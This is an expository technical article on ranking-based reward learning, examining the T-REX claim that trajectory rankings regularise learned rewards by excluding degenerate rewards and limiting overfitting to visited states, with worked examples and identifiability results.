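# Ranking-based reward learning as a regulariser: degenerate rewards and overfitting to visited states

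## Reproducing an expert and ranking trajectories

Reward learning methods infer an agent's objective from human behaviour or judgement, so that an engineer does not have to write it by hand. Some learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or program doing the task, and others from rankings, in which a judge states which of several attempts is better. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) combines the two. Its method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), learns a reward function from mediocre demonstrations ranked from worst to best. Agents trained on the learned reward often outperformed the best demonstration. The paper attributes this partly to a regularising effect of the ranking, which would rule out degenerate reward functions and keep the learner from overfitting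 to the few states that a demonstrator happens to visit. This explanation is plausible, but it combines several mechanisms, and some could be at work without the others.

### States, policies and return

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) sets out in full. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the joint positions and speeds of a simulated robot. The agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state with some probability, and a reward function assigns a number to what happened. A policy gives the probability that the agent chooses each action in each state.

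One run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states it passed through, with or without the actions. A shorter piece of a trajectory is a segment. The return of a trajectory $\tau$ is the sum of its rewards,

$$J(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$ the return is a plain sum. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

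All this requires a reward function, and for many tasks nobody can write a good one. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, and perhaps prefers the middle lane and avoids changing lanes too often. A reward function needs an exact weight for each of these, and Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could specify the weights, even though both could drive. In practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. But a simple formula may capture the intention only roughly, and the agent can then score well on it without doing what anyone wanted.

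The argument for learning a reward, rather than learning the behaviour directly, is that a reward carries over to new circumstances better than a list of actions does. Highway traffic is different every time, so replaying the expert's movements is useless, but the expert's reasons for those movements still apply. Below, the true reward is the function that the demonstrator or judge cares about, which the learner never sees, and a reward model is the learner's estimate of it, usually a neural network.

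### Three objectives

Behavioural cloning copies the expert's actions without using a reward. It treats each state-action pair in the demonstrations as a training example and picks the policy parameters that make the demonstrated actions most probable, as one would train a classifier. Its weakness, as *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) describes it, is that errors compound. A small mistake takes the agent slightly off the expert's path, where it has fewer examples to go by, so the next mistake tends to be larger. Cloning therefore tends to need a lot of data, and even a perfect clone performs only as well as the expert.

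Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would make the expert's behaviour optimal. Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state. Their algorithm finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats until the margin is negligible. The result performs nearly as well as the expert on the true reward, although the algorithm may never recover that reward. Ho and Ermon showed that a common form of IRL, followed by reinforcement learning on its output, amounts to matching the expert's occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits. Their adversarial imitation method matches this distribution directly. A classifier learns to tell the expert's states and actions from the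 learner's, and the learner trains until the classifier can no longer do so.

Learning from rankings does not require the assumption that any demonstration is close to optimal. T-REX looks for a reward model that gives each better trajectory a higher return than each worse one. Brown and colleagues write that standard IRL seeks a reward that "justifies" the demonstrations, while T-REX seeks one that "explains" their ranking. Suppose three runs of a simulated robot, ranked from worst to best, cover one, three and five metres. A learner that treats these runs as expert behaviour will look for a reward under which moving a few metres is close to optimal. A learner that uses the ranking can infer a reward proportional to distance, which gives a twenty-metre run a higher return than any run in the data. Ordering such better runs correctly is called extrapolation, and it is not guaranteed. If the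 robot also held its body higher in the longer runs, for example, a reward for height would fit the same ranking.

### The ranking loss

To train a network on rankings one needs a quantity that is low when the order comes out right. Write $\hat r$ for the reward model and $\hat J(\tau)$ for the return it predicts, without discounting. For a pair in which $\tau_j$ is better than $\tau_i$, the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, gives the probability that a judge prefers $\tau_j$ as

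$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{\exp \hat J(\tau_j)}{\exp \hat J(\tau_i) + \exp \hat J(\tau_j)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(\hat J(\tau_i) - \hat J(\tau_j)\big)}.$$

The ranking loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, summed over all ranked pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j).$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the predicted returns to Elo points in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) still presents the formula as the standard way to learn a reward from preferences.

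For two trajectories of three states each, a reward model might assign 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 to the states of the worse one, for a return of 0.5, and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 to the states of the better one, for a return of 1.5. The returns differ by 1, so the probability of the correct ranking is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the returns were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. A model that predicts zero reward for every state gives a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69.

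If every predicted reward in this example doubles, the difference between the returns becomes 2 and the loss falls to 0.13, although the order has not changed. Training on a clean pair therefore keeps widening the gap unless something else limits it. Adding 10 to the reward of every state raises both returns by 30 and leaves the loss unchanged. Christiano and colleagues rescale their learned rewards to zero mean and a fixed spread because comparisons don't determine the zero point.

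The loss also determines how credit is assigned to individual states. A judge ranks whole trajectories without identifying which states made one better. Each training step raises the predicted reward of states in the better trajectory and lowers that of states in the worse one, by an amount proportional to one minus the probability, here 0.27. A state that occurs equally often in both gets no net change. Over many pairs, states that are more common in better trajectories end up with high rewards and states that are more common in worse ones end up with low rewards, whether or not they caused the difference. If the reward model were a table with one entry per state, states outside the data would keep their initial values. A neural network changes those values too, based on features the states share with states in the data, which makes extrapolation possible but can also make the extrapolation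 wrong.

Practitioners usually apply the loss to trajectory segments. T-REX draws segments from two ranked trajectories and gives each segment the rank of its trajectory. This produces many more training examples but mislabels some, because a poor trajectory can contain a good segment. Christiano and colleagues instead ask people to compare clips of one to two seconds directly. They also assume a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even on easy comparisons. When the person judges two clips equally good, the label is split evenly between them, and the loss is lowest when their predicted returns are equal.

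### Earlier work on judged trajectories

Researchers used comparisons to learn rewards before deep learning adopted the idea. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Evaluation*, da Silva, Costa and Lima (2006) replaced the expert with an evaluator who cannot perform the task or write down a reward but can say which of two behaviours is better. Each answer becomes a linear inequality on the feature weights, and the algorithm keeps the weights that satisfy every inequality. They also pointed out that a constant reward always solves the original IRL problem. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had characterised the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal and used heuristics to choose among them, such as preferring rewards that make the expert's policy better than the alternatives by as much as possible.

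Their simulated rescue robots show how much the learned weights depend on what the compared behaviours contain. The true objective penalised walking, doors and stairs with weights of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. One robot could neither open doors nor climb stairs. After three questions to the evaluator, its algorithm stopped with weights of about a third each, which was enough for that robot to act optimally. With the same weights, a robot that could open doors scored −0.870, while the best possible score was −0.768. The first robot's comparisons were accurate, but none of them involved a door. The weights that the door-opening robot learned for itself, after 15 questions, gave the best possible score on all three robots.

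*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) describes a loop in which the robot demonstrates a candidate policy, the expert ranks it against others, the algorithm updates its estimate of the return, and the robot uses that estimate to build new candidates. *APRIL* (2012) works similarly, keeping an archive of every trajectory the expert has seen and fitting a utility function to all the ranking constraints so far. Kaufmann and colleagues trace today's reinforcement learning from human feedback to this line of work and to a second 2011 paper that developed the idea independently.

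*Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has an expert give each trajectory a numerical score, then recovers a reward using a form of least-squares regression. The trajectories can come from any policy, good or bad, including from old logs. A score shows how much better one trajectory is than another as well as which is better, so it carries more information than a rank, provided that the expert can score consistently.

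Christiano and colleagues applied comparisons to neural networks, Atari games and simulated robots, with people judging clips while the agent trained. Brown and colleagues kept the same loss but completed the ranking before any policy training, so the reward model is never corrected on the states that the new policy reaches. Its rewards for those states depend entirely on generalisation, which is why overfitting matters so much to their method.

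### Overfitting and regularisation

A model overfits when it learns accidents of its training examples as well as the underlying pattern, so it does worse on new examples than on those it was trained on. The risk is higher when the model is more flexible or the training data is smaller or less varied. A regulariser is anything that narrows the range of solutions a model can learn so that it does better on unseen data. Common ones are a penalty on large network weights and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Christiano and colleagues used both, though dropout only in some domains. They held out 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the comparisons and tuned the weight penalty to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

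IRL is especially prone to this overfitting. Ho and Ermon note that a learner free to choose any function of states and actions as its reward "can easily overfit when provided a finite dataset". In a large environment, a few demonstrations leave most states and actions with a count of zero, so a learner that matched those counts exactly would have to avoid everything the expert did not happen to do. Ho and Ermon therefore add a regulariser to the objective. Abbeel and Ng restricted the reward to combinations of a few hand-picked features. This also regularises, but the method fails to imitate the expert if no combination explains the expert well.

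A reward model can overfit in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can fit the rankings in the training set but misrank new pairs of the same kind, which a held-out set of comparisons will reveal. It can also rank such pairs well but assign arbitrary values to states that appear in none of the trajectories. Held-out comparisons from the same source will not reveal this, because they lack the same states. Kaufmann and colleagues point out the underlying mismatch, which is that the reward model is fitted to comparisons but then used to train an agent, and the resulting policy may be suboptimal. An agent trained to maximise predicted reward will leave the familiar states if the model predicts higher reward elsewhere.

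### The claim of 2019

In the introduction to the T-REX paper, Brown and colleagues suggest that rankings can help against both kinds of overfitting. They acknowledge that the reward model could overfit to the rankings, but report that it predicted the returns of much better trajectories well, which they call "likely due to the powerful regularizing effect" of many pairwise constraints. Their example is the all-zero reward, which makes any demonstration optimal but is ruled out by a single pair of unequal rank. They add that, when the network learns from high-dimensional data such as images, the same effect "can also help" against overfitting to the small part of the state space that a demonstrator visits, because ranked suboptimal trajectories supply varied data. They offer regularisation as a conjecture about why the method worked, since their experiments test only whether it did.

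The claim has three parts that evidence can test separately:

(a) Any pair of trajectories with a strict order between them excludes the all-zero reward.

(b) Many pairwise constraints together restrain the network, so that it also orders unseen trajectories correctly.

(c) Ranked suboptimal trajectories show the network more of the state space than good demonstrations alone would.

Parts (a) and (b) concern the objective, which the learner has to satisfy whatever trajectories it receives, while part (c) concerns the data. The paper groups all three under one "regularizing effect". The follow-up, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), also groups them, saying that strict ranking removes constant rewards and, in the next sentence, that it teaches both what to do and what to avoid.

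Part (a) follows from logic alone but establishes little, since a reward can differ from zero and still be useless. The argument depends mostly on part (b), which is the hardest to assess. The number of ranked pairs can overstate how much the ranking constrains the reward. Twelve ranked trajectories, the number T-REX used for each Atari game, form 66 pairs, but the 11 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking already imply the other 55. Cutting the trajectories into segments creates thousands of distinct pairs, but they all come from the same twelve runs and some have wrong labels. The robot experiments also did not rely on ranking alone to prevent overfitting, since the researchers averaged five separately trained networks for that purpose.

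Part (c) would hold to some degree for any method that could use the same trajectories. Most imitation methods cannot, because they copy whatever trajectories they are given, so bad runs make them worse. A method that uses bad runs needs a label that marks them as bad, which could be a ranking, a score, or a division into successes and failures. A fair test of the ranking therefore keeps the trajectories fixed and changes only the form of the label or the objective, while a test of the data keeps the ranking loss and narrows the range of trajectories.

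## Theory: which reward functions a ranking excludes

A ranking excludes the all-zero reward, subject to a condition about ties. This is the easiest part of the 2019 claim to check because it needs no experiment. But methods that use no ranking can also exclude this reward, and many other useless rewards are consistent with a ranking.

### The all-zero reward

In symbols, the IRL condition that the expert's policy $\pi_E$ is optimal is

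$$J(\pi_E) \ge J(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

If the reward is zero in every state, every policy has a return of zero and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which holds whatever the expert did. An algorithm that accepted the first reward to meet the condition could output this one, and an agent trained on it would have no reason to choose one action over another.

A single strictly ranked pair of trajectories is enough to exclude a reward that is zero everywhere. If $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$, the learned reward must satisfy $\hat J(\tau_j) > \hat J(\tau_i)$, but a zero reward gives both trajectories a return of 0.

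This holds only if the inequality is strict. If an algorithm encodes the ranking as $\hat J(\tau_j) \ge \hat J(\tau_i)$, the all-zero reward again meets every constraint. Brown and colleagues use this weak form in their follow-up paper to prove the second proposition discussed below, so the sets of rewards in that proof still contain zero, although their text adds that strictly ranked demonstrations eliminate it. A strict inequality excludes zero but not rewards close to it. For example, a reward one millionth the size of the true one still orders every pair correctly. This doesn't matter to an agent that only looks for the best policy, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. But an algorithm that enforces only the inequalities can end up arbitrarily close to zero unless something else, such as a minimum gap, prevents it.

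### Zero under the ranking loss

T-REX minimises a loss instead of solving inequalities. At zero reward, each pair has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, so the total loss for the 66 pairs from twelve trajectories is about 46. The gradient at this point determines whether training moves away from it.

Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $\hat r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. Let $\Phi(\tau)$ be the feature counts of a trajectory, that is, its features summed over all its states, so that its predicted return is $w \cdot \Phi(\tau)$. For a pair with $\tau_j$ better than $\tau_i$, write $\Delta = \Phi(\tau_j) - \Phi(\tau_i)$. The loss and its gradient are

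$$\ell(w) = \log\big(1 + e^{-w\cdot\Delta}\big), \qquad \nabla \ell(w) = -\frac{\Delta}{1 + e^{w\cdot\Delta}}, \qquad \nabla \ell(0) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta.$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the first step raises the weight of every feature that is more common in the better trajectory, in proportion to the difference in counts, $\Delta$. The weights stay at zero only if these differences sum to zero over all pairs. That happens when the two trajectories in each pair have the same feature counts, or when the pairs cancel each other out. It cannot happen if some weight vector $w^*$ ranks every pair strictly correctly, because $w^*\cdot\Delta$ is then positive for each pair, so the differences cannot sum to zero.

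The loss is convex in $w$, so if its gradient is zero at $w = 0$, then $w = 0$ is the best fit. A ranking therefore does not exclude the all-zero reward when the features don't capture what made one trajectory better. For example, if the only feature is a robot's colour, a learner will fit the all-zero reward to a ranking by distance.

By the same calculation, the highest- and lowest-ranked trajectories influence the first step most, and the middle ones contribute little. In a ranking of $m$ trajectories, the one in position $k$ from the bottom is the better member of $k-1$ pairs and the worse member of $m-k$, so its feature counts enter the first step with a weight proportional to $2k-m-1$. For twelve trajectories, these weights run from −11 for the lowest-ranked to +11 for the highest-ranked, with −1 and +1 for the middle two.

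For a neural network, the activations of the last hidden layer serve as the features. If all the network's weights and biases were exactly zero, training would not change them, because the features would also be zero and, with segments of equal length, the last bias would have no gradient. Random initial weights avoid this.

### Excluding zero without a ranking

IRL methods excluded the all-zero reward long before T-REX. Ng and Russell prefer rewards that put the expert far ahead of the alternatives. The all-zero reward gives the expert no lead, so any reward that does is preferred to it. Abbeel and Ng's search for the widest margin has the same effect. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, trace the margin requirement to maximum margin planning, a 2006 method, and describe T-REX as a return of that idea for suboptimal data.

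Penalties on the size of the weights, by contrast, pull the reward towards zero. A squared penalty shrinks the solution without making it exactly zero, because its slope at zero is zero. A penalty on absolute values can make the all-zero reward the best solution, even though that reward ranks no pair correctly. This happens if the penalty's strength exceeds the magnitude of the ranking loss's gradient at zero for every feature. So a learner trained on a strict ranking can still return a degenerate reward because of its regulariser.

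Maximum-entropy IRL excludes the zero reward in a different way. It assumes that the expert takes better actions more often, rather than always taking the best one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ as proportional to $\exp(\beta Q(s,a))$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of the action, including a bonus for acting unpredictably later, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the expert favours better actions. If the reward is zero everywhere, all actions have the same value and the formula predicts uniformly random behaviour, so zero is the best explanation only for an expert who appears to act at random.

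Suppose an expert repeatedly faces the same choice between two actions and takes the first 90 times out of 100. With $\beta = 1$, zero reward gives each action a probability of one half, so the loss is log 2 per choice, the same as for each pair in the ranking loss. A reward difference of log 9, about 2.2, reproduces the observed frequencies and lowers the average loss to 0.33, so the learner arrives at a non-zero reward without any rankings.

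Maximum-entropy IRL and ranking-based learning take similar first steps when the weights start at zero. Maximum-entropy IRL moves the weights towards the difference between the expert's feature counts and those of a random policy, while ranking-based learning moves them towards the difference between better and worse runs. One could say that maximum-entropy IRL ranks the expert above random behaviour. D-REX, the method in Brown and colleagues' follow-up, adds increasing random noise to a cloned policy and ranks the noisier runs lower. Brown and colleagues similarly describe two earlier maximum-entropy methods, which used random or slightly perturbed trajectories, as special cases of D-REX with a single level of noise.

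Other methods can therefore also exclude the all-zero reward, but a ranking does so without assuming that any trajectory is close to optimal and without computing a policy for each candidate reward.

### Constant rewards and visited states

A constant reward $c$ is almost as degenerate as a zero reward. Without discounting, it gives a trajectory of $T$ steps a return of $cT$, so two trajectories of equal length tie. A strict ranking between them therefore excludes every constant reward, and the loss is log 2 for any $c$. T-REX trains on pairs of segments of the same length (50 steps in the robot tasks), so a constant reward cannot lower its loss.

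When runs differ in length, a positive constant reward favours survival. Suppose a run of 500 steps ranks above one of 200 steps. A constant of 0.01 per step gives returns of 5 and 2, so the correct order has a probability of 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. If longer runs always rank higher in the data, every positive constant reproduces the entire ranking, and a larger one fits better. This is a realistic danger in games that end when the player loses, or in simulations that stop when a robot falls over. An agent trained on such a reward learns only to stay alive. That can be enough to score well in some games, so +1 per step is a useful baseline. In a task where faster is better, such as finding an exit, a negative constant fits just as well.

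A single pair can exclude all positive constant rewards if it ranks a short, good run above a long, poor one. Comparing segments of equal length excludes them without such a pair, but the loss then no longer depends on how long a run lasted. If survival matters, the network has to infer it from the states' appearance.

Another degenerate reward, which bears directly on overfitting, gives the same positive amount to everything that occurs in the demonstrations and zero to everything else. Kim and colleagues use this reward in a proof, where it makes every demonstrator optimal, even the poor ones. An agent trained on it would learn only to stay where demonstrators had been. A strict ranking of equal-length demonstrations excludes this reward too, because it gives them all the same return.

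A ranking by itself excludes the pure form of this overfitting, but not the unlimited number of rewards that combine it with another reward. For example, adding 100 to the true reward of every state in the data raises the totals of all training trajectories of a given length equally, so their order stays the same. An agent trained on this reward will avoid unfamiliar states even where they are better. Subtracting 100 instead also leaves the order unchanged, but the agent will head for unfamiliar states whatever they contain. No ranking of these trajectories can distinguish the two rewards, so which one is learned depends on how the network generalises or on further data that visits more states.

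### An example with three actions

The follow-up paper by Brown and colleagues contains two propositions on what a ranking adds to an optimal demonstration. The first uses an environment with a single decision. Suppose, for example, that a robot with a parcel to deliver can choose action $a$, which delivers it on time (true reward 10), action $b$, which destroys it (−100), or action $c$, which delivers it late (9).

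The expert chooses $a$. An IRL algorithm that only has to make this choice optimal may return a reward of 1 for on time and 0 for both other outcomes. The robot will then act correctly, but its reward is the same for a late parcel and a destroyed one. If a judge ranks the three outcomes as on time, late, destroyed, the ranking excludes this reward, because late must have a higher return than destroyed.

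The difference matters once circumstances change. Brown and colleagues consider a case in which action $a$ starts to lead to the worst outcome. Under the IRL reward, all three actions are then worth 0, and a robot that picks among them at random destroys the parcel two times out of three. Under any reward that respects the ranking, the robot chooses $c$.

The proposition claims only that such cases exist. IRL could have returned a better reward, including the true one, so the example compares an unlucky result of IRL with what any correct use of the ranking guarantees. The ranking-based learner also received three trajectories, including the only examples of a late and a destroyed parcel, while IRL received one. Scores of 10, 9 and −100 for the same three trajectories would have been at least as informative as the ranking.

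They would have been more informative. Rewards of 10 for on time, 1 for late and 0 for destroyed also respect the ranking, but they make a late parcel look almost as bad as a destroyed one. If the floor becomes slippery, so that action $a$ destroys the parcel one time in ten, the true value of $a$ is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and the robot should choose $c$, which is worth 9. Under the learned reward, $a$ is worth 9 and $c$ is worth 1, so the robot chooses $a$. The ranking was complete and correct, but it did not include how much better one outcome was than another.

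### Ranking as a smaller set of rewards

Brown and colleagues' second proposition compares how many rewards remain in each case. They again assume the reward is a weighted sum of features, and they limit the length of the weight vector $w$ to 1 so that the set of possible rewards has a finite volume. They define reward ambiguity as the volume of the set of weight vectors that fit the data.

Let $\Phi_\pi$ be the expected discounted feature counts of a policy. Knowing that $\pi^*$ is optimal restricts the weights to

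$$H_{\text{opt}} = \bigcap_{\pi} \{\, w : w\cdot(\Phi_{\pi^*} - \Phi_{\pi}) \ge 0 \,\}.$$

Each condition cuts the space of weights in two with a flat boundary through the origin and keeps one side, a half-space. A complete ranking of the policies gives one half-space for every pair in which $\pi_i$ is at least as good as $\pi_j$:

$$H_{\text{ranked}} = \bigcap_{\pi_i \succeq \pi_j} \{\, w : w\cdot(\Phi_{\pi_i} - \Phi_{\pi_j}) \ge 0 \,\}.$$

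The second list of conditions includes the first, since $\pi^*$ is at the top of the ranking. Everything in $H_{\text{ranked}}$ is therefore also in $H_{\text{opt}}$, so the volume of $H_{\text{ranked}}$ cannot be larger than that of $H_{\text{opt}}$.

In the parcel example, the weights are the rewards of the three outcomes, and by symmetry each of their six possible orders takes up one sixth of the volume. The learner can infer from the expert's choice that on time comes first, which leaves two orders, or a third of the volume. The ranking leaves one order, or a sixth. This halves the ambiguity, but the proposition guarantees only that ambiguity will not increase. For example, if distance travelled is the only feature, an optimal demonstration already shows that its weight is not negative, and a ranking by distance adds nothing. In general, how quickly the volume shrinks depends on which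 pairs the judge compares.

The proposition does not cover the all-zero reward, because a single point has no volume and excluding it leaves this measure unchanged. The same is true of the line of constant rewards in the parcel example. Removing degenerate rewards is therefore a separate benefit from reducing ambiguity.

The proposition also assumes a ranking of every policy, including the optimal one, whereas T-REX has a dozen trajectories and usually no optimal one. If the judge only ranks a late parcel above a destroyed one, half the volume of reward functions remains, compared with a third after one optimal demonstration. Good demonstrations can therefore exclude more rewards than a ranking of bad ones. The ranking has the advantage when the best available run is a late delivery. IRL would treat that run as optimal and keep only rewards under which late is at least as good as on time,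 which excludes the true reward. The ranking keeps more rewards, including the true one.

### Bounds on suboptimality

Suboptimal runs can reduce ambiguity without a ranking if the learner knows a limit on how bad they are. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024), the learner observes one optimal expert and several weaker ones, as a racing team might observe professionals, test drivers and young talents. For each weaker expert, the learner knows an upper limit $\xi$ on how much less return that expert gets than the optimal one from any starting state. The feasible reward set contains every reward that makes the optimal expert optimal and keeps each weaker expert within its limit.

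In one example from Poiani and colleagues, the optimal expert takes the first of two actions and a weaker expert takes the second. Both actions have rewards between 0 and 1. Optimality requires the first reward to be at least as large as the second, which leaves half of the possible combinations. The limit on the weaker expert's loss also requires the difference to be at most $\xi$. For $\xi = 0.2$, only 18 per cent of all combinations remain. The weaker expert adds no information if it acts like the optimal one, or if its limit is so loose that every reward meets it. It is most informative when it acts very differently from the optimal expert but loses little reward. The smaller set takes more data to estimate because the learner must also observe the weaker experts. Poiani and colleagues show that the number of samples needed can rise steeply when these experts rarely take some of their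 actions.

This information complements a ranking. A strict ranking requires the difference between two experts to be greater than zero, while the limit stops it from being too large. The all-zero reward, the most degenerate of all, meets every limit because no expert is suboptimal under it. A learner that uses only the limits can therefore discard almost two thirds of the rewards left by an optimal demonstration and still return this one.

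Kim and colleagues consider a setting without an optimal expert. Each demonstrator has a declared limit on its suboptimality, and the feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy all the limits. Rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1. This excludes the all-zero reward but allows the constant reward, which they identify as a degenerate solution.

A new demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set. It is certain to shrink the set if it spends a share $\alpha$ of its discounted time on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and its declared limit is below $\alpha$ divided by the number of pairs visited before. With 10 previously visited pairs and a share of 0.3, the limit has to be below 0.03. The proof uses the reward for visited pairs described above, which was feasible until the new demonstrator ruled it out by performing well elsewhere. This result makes precise the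 idea that varied data counters overfitting to visited states, and it needs no ranking.

Kim and colleagues tested the approach in a grid of 20 by 20 squares with 20 portals that move the agent elsewhere. In one test, each demonstrator knew the correct use of only one portal, so none was close to optimal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. They left out ranking methods, stating without figures that these did worse, and their demonstrators had no strict order anyway. This is a real limitation of rankings, because people who are equally good at different things can teach a learner a lot without providing a pair in which one is strictly better than the other.

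In a second experiment, on a small language model that had to call arithmetic tools in the right order, their method's reward ranked the optimal answer above a nearly optimal one in 70 per cent of cases on average, compared with 32 per cent for maximum-entropy IRL. A constant reward would have scored 50 per cent, so a non-degenerate reward can still do worse than a degenerate one.

Kim and colleagues also constructed a case in which minimising the ranking loss leads to a bad reward. A demonstrator chooses once among three actions, and only the first has any value. A good demonstrator always takes the first action, a bad one always takes the third, and two mediocre ones nearly always take the second, with a small chance, say 1 per cent, of taking the first. The judge ranks the good demonstrator and both mediocre ones above the bad one. With rewards that add up to 1, the true reward puts everything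 on the first action and has a loss of 1.69. Putting everything on the second action gives a loss of 1.33, which is the best fit. It fits better because two of the three comparisons are between a mediocre demonstrator and the bad one, and the true reward separates them by only 0.01.

This result depends on how the case is built. The winning reward violates the ranking by giving the good and the bad demonstrator the same return, so strict inequalities would have excluded it. The judge also never compared the good demonstrator with the mediocre ones. Adding those two comparisons makes the true reward the best fit, so the example is not an argument against a complete ranking. It does show that minimising a loss can produce a tie that the ranking forbids, if the size of the reward is limited and the tie improves the fit elsewhere.

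Kim and colleagues show that constant rewards are no longer feasible if a ranking also requires one demonstrator to outperform another by a fixed positive amount. These amounts add up across the ranking. If the first demonstrator must beat the second by at least 0.1, and the second must beat the third by at least 0.1, then the best and worst policies must differ by at least 0.2 under any feasible reward.

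### What a complete ranking leaves open

Even unlimited comparisons from a perfect judge would not distinguish some rewards from each other. Skalse and colleagues call a reward partially identifiable when several rewards produce the same data, and they work out which rewards do so for each type of data. They also ask whether the remaining differences matter for a given use. If all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same best policy, any of them is enough to find that policy.

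One such difference is potential shaping. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state, with zero for states that end a run, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$r'(s,s') = r(s,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

(This $\Phi$ is unrelated to the feature counts above.) Over a whole trajectory, the potential added at each step cancels against the one subtracted at the next, leaving only the starting potential. Suppose an agent in a corridor moves from A to B and from B to the goal, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The return from A is 0.9. If B has a potential of 5 and the other states have zero, the reward is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for the step from A to B and 1 − 5 = −4 for the step to the goal. The return is still 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9, but someone who read these rewards step by step would conclude that the designer wanted the agent to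 reach B and avoid the goal.

Shaping lowers the return of every complete trajectory by the potential of its first state. If all starting states have the same potential, comparing complete trajectories cannot reveal the shaping. This is harmless, because shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. If the starting states have different potentials, even a shaped version of the all-zero reward can reproduce a ranking. For example, if the better runs in the data all began in easier positions, this reward can order them perfectly, even though it has no effect on which behaviour is best.

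Potential shaping also explains when adding a constant to the reward matters. In a task that never ends, adding $c$ to every reward is the same as shaping with a potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere, so it is harmless. In a task that can end, final states must have zero potential, so shaping would have to add all future bonuses to the reward when the run ended. A plain constant does not do this, so the agent gains by staying alive if $c$ is positive.

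The results below apply to complete trajectories from the usual starting states, and come from the theorems of Skalse and colleagues and the parcel example. Here, a noiseless judge always picks the trajectory with the higher return, and a noisy judge makes mistakes with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry model.

| Change to the true reward | Can a noiseless judge's choices reveal it? | Can a noisy judge's choices reveal it? | Same best behaviour in the same environment? | Same best behaviour if the dynamics change? |
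|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying it by a positive number | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shaping with equal potential at every start | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Changing rewards for steps the agent can never reach | No | No | Yes | Not if the steps become reachable |
| Stretching some differences while keeping the order | Not in some environments | Yes | Not if outcomes involve chance | Not in general |

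A judge who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't, because the frequency of the mistakes depends on the difference in return between the two trajectories. With $\beta = 1$, such a judge picks the better trajectory 73 per cent of the time if the returns differ by 1 and 88 per cent of the time if they differ by 2. A perfect judge picks the better trajectory every time in both cases. This advantage requires many repeated judgements of each pair and errors of exactly the assumed form. Other kinds of error may not give the same information.

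T-REX cannot use it. The loss assumes a noisy judge, but in the robot experiments Brown and colleagues ranked the trajectories by their true returns, so each pair has one label and no frequency. The noiseless column therefore applies, and the data does not determine the scale of the learned reward. The scale does not matter if the learner only maximises this reward. In the robot tasks, however, they add a standard penalty for large joint forces. The balance between reward and penalty depends on the scale, which they set by dividing each network's output by its standard deviation. The scale also matters for agents that receive a bonus for acting randomly, since a smaller reward makes the bonus more important.

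Comparing pieces of trajectories can determine more about the reward than comparing complete trajectories. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of pieces of any length determine the reward of every step that is possible in the environment. These comparisons include a single step against no step at all, which fixes the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues did not show people such pairs, so their comparisons did not determine the zero point. The result also does not cover T-REX, which gives each segment the rank of its full trajectory without anyone judging the segment itself.

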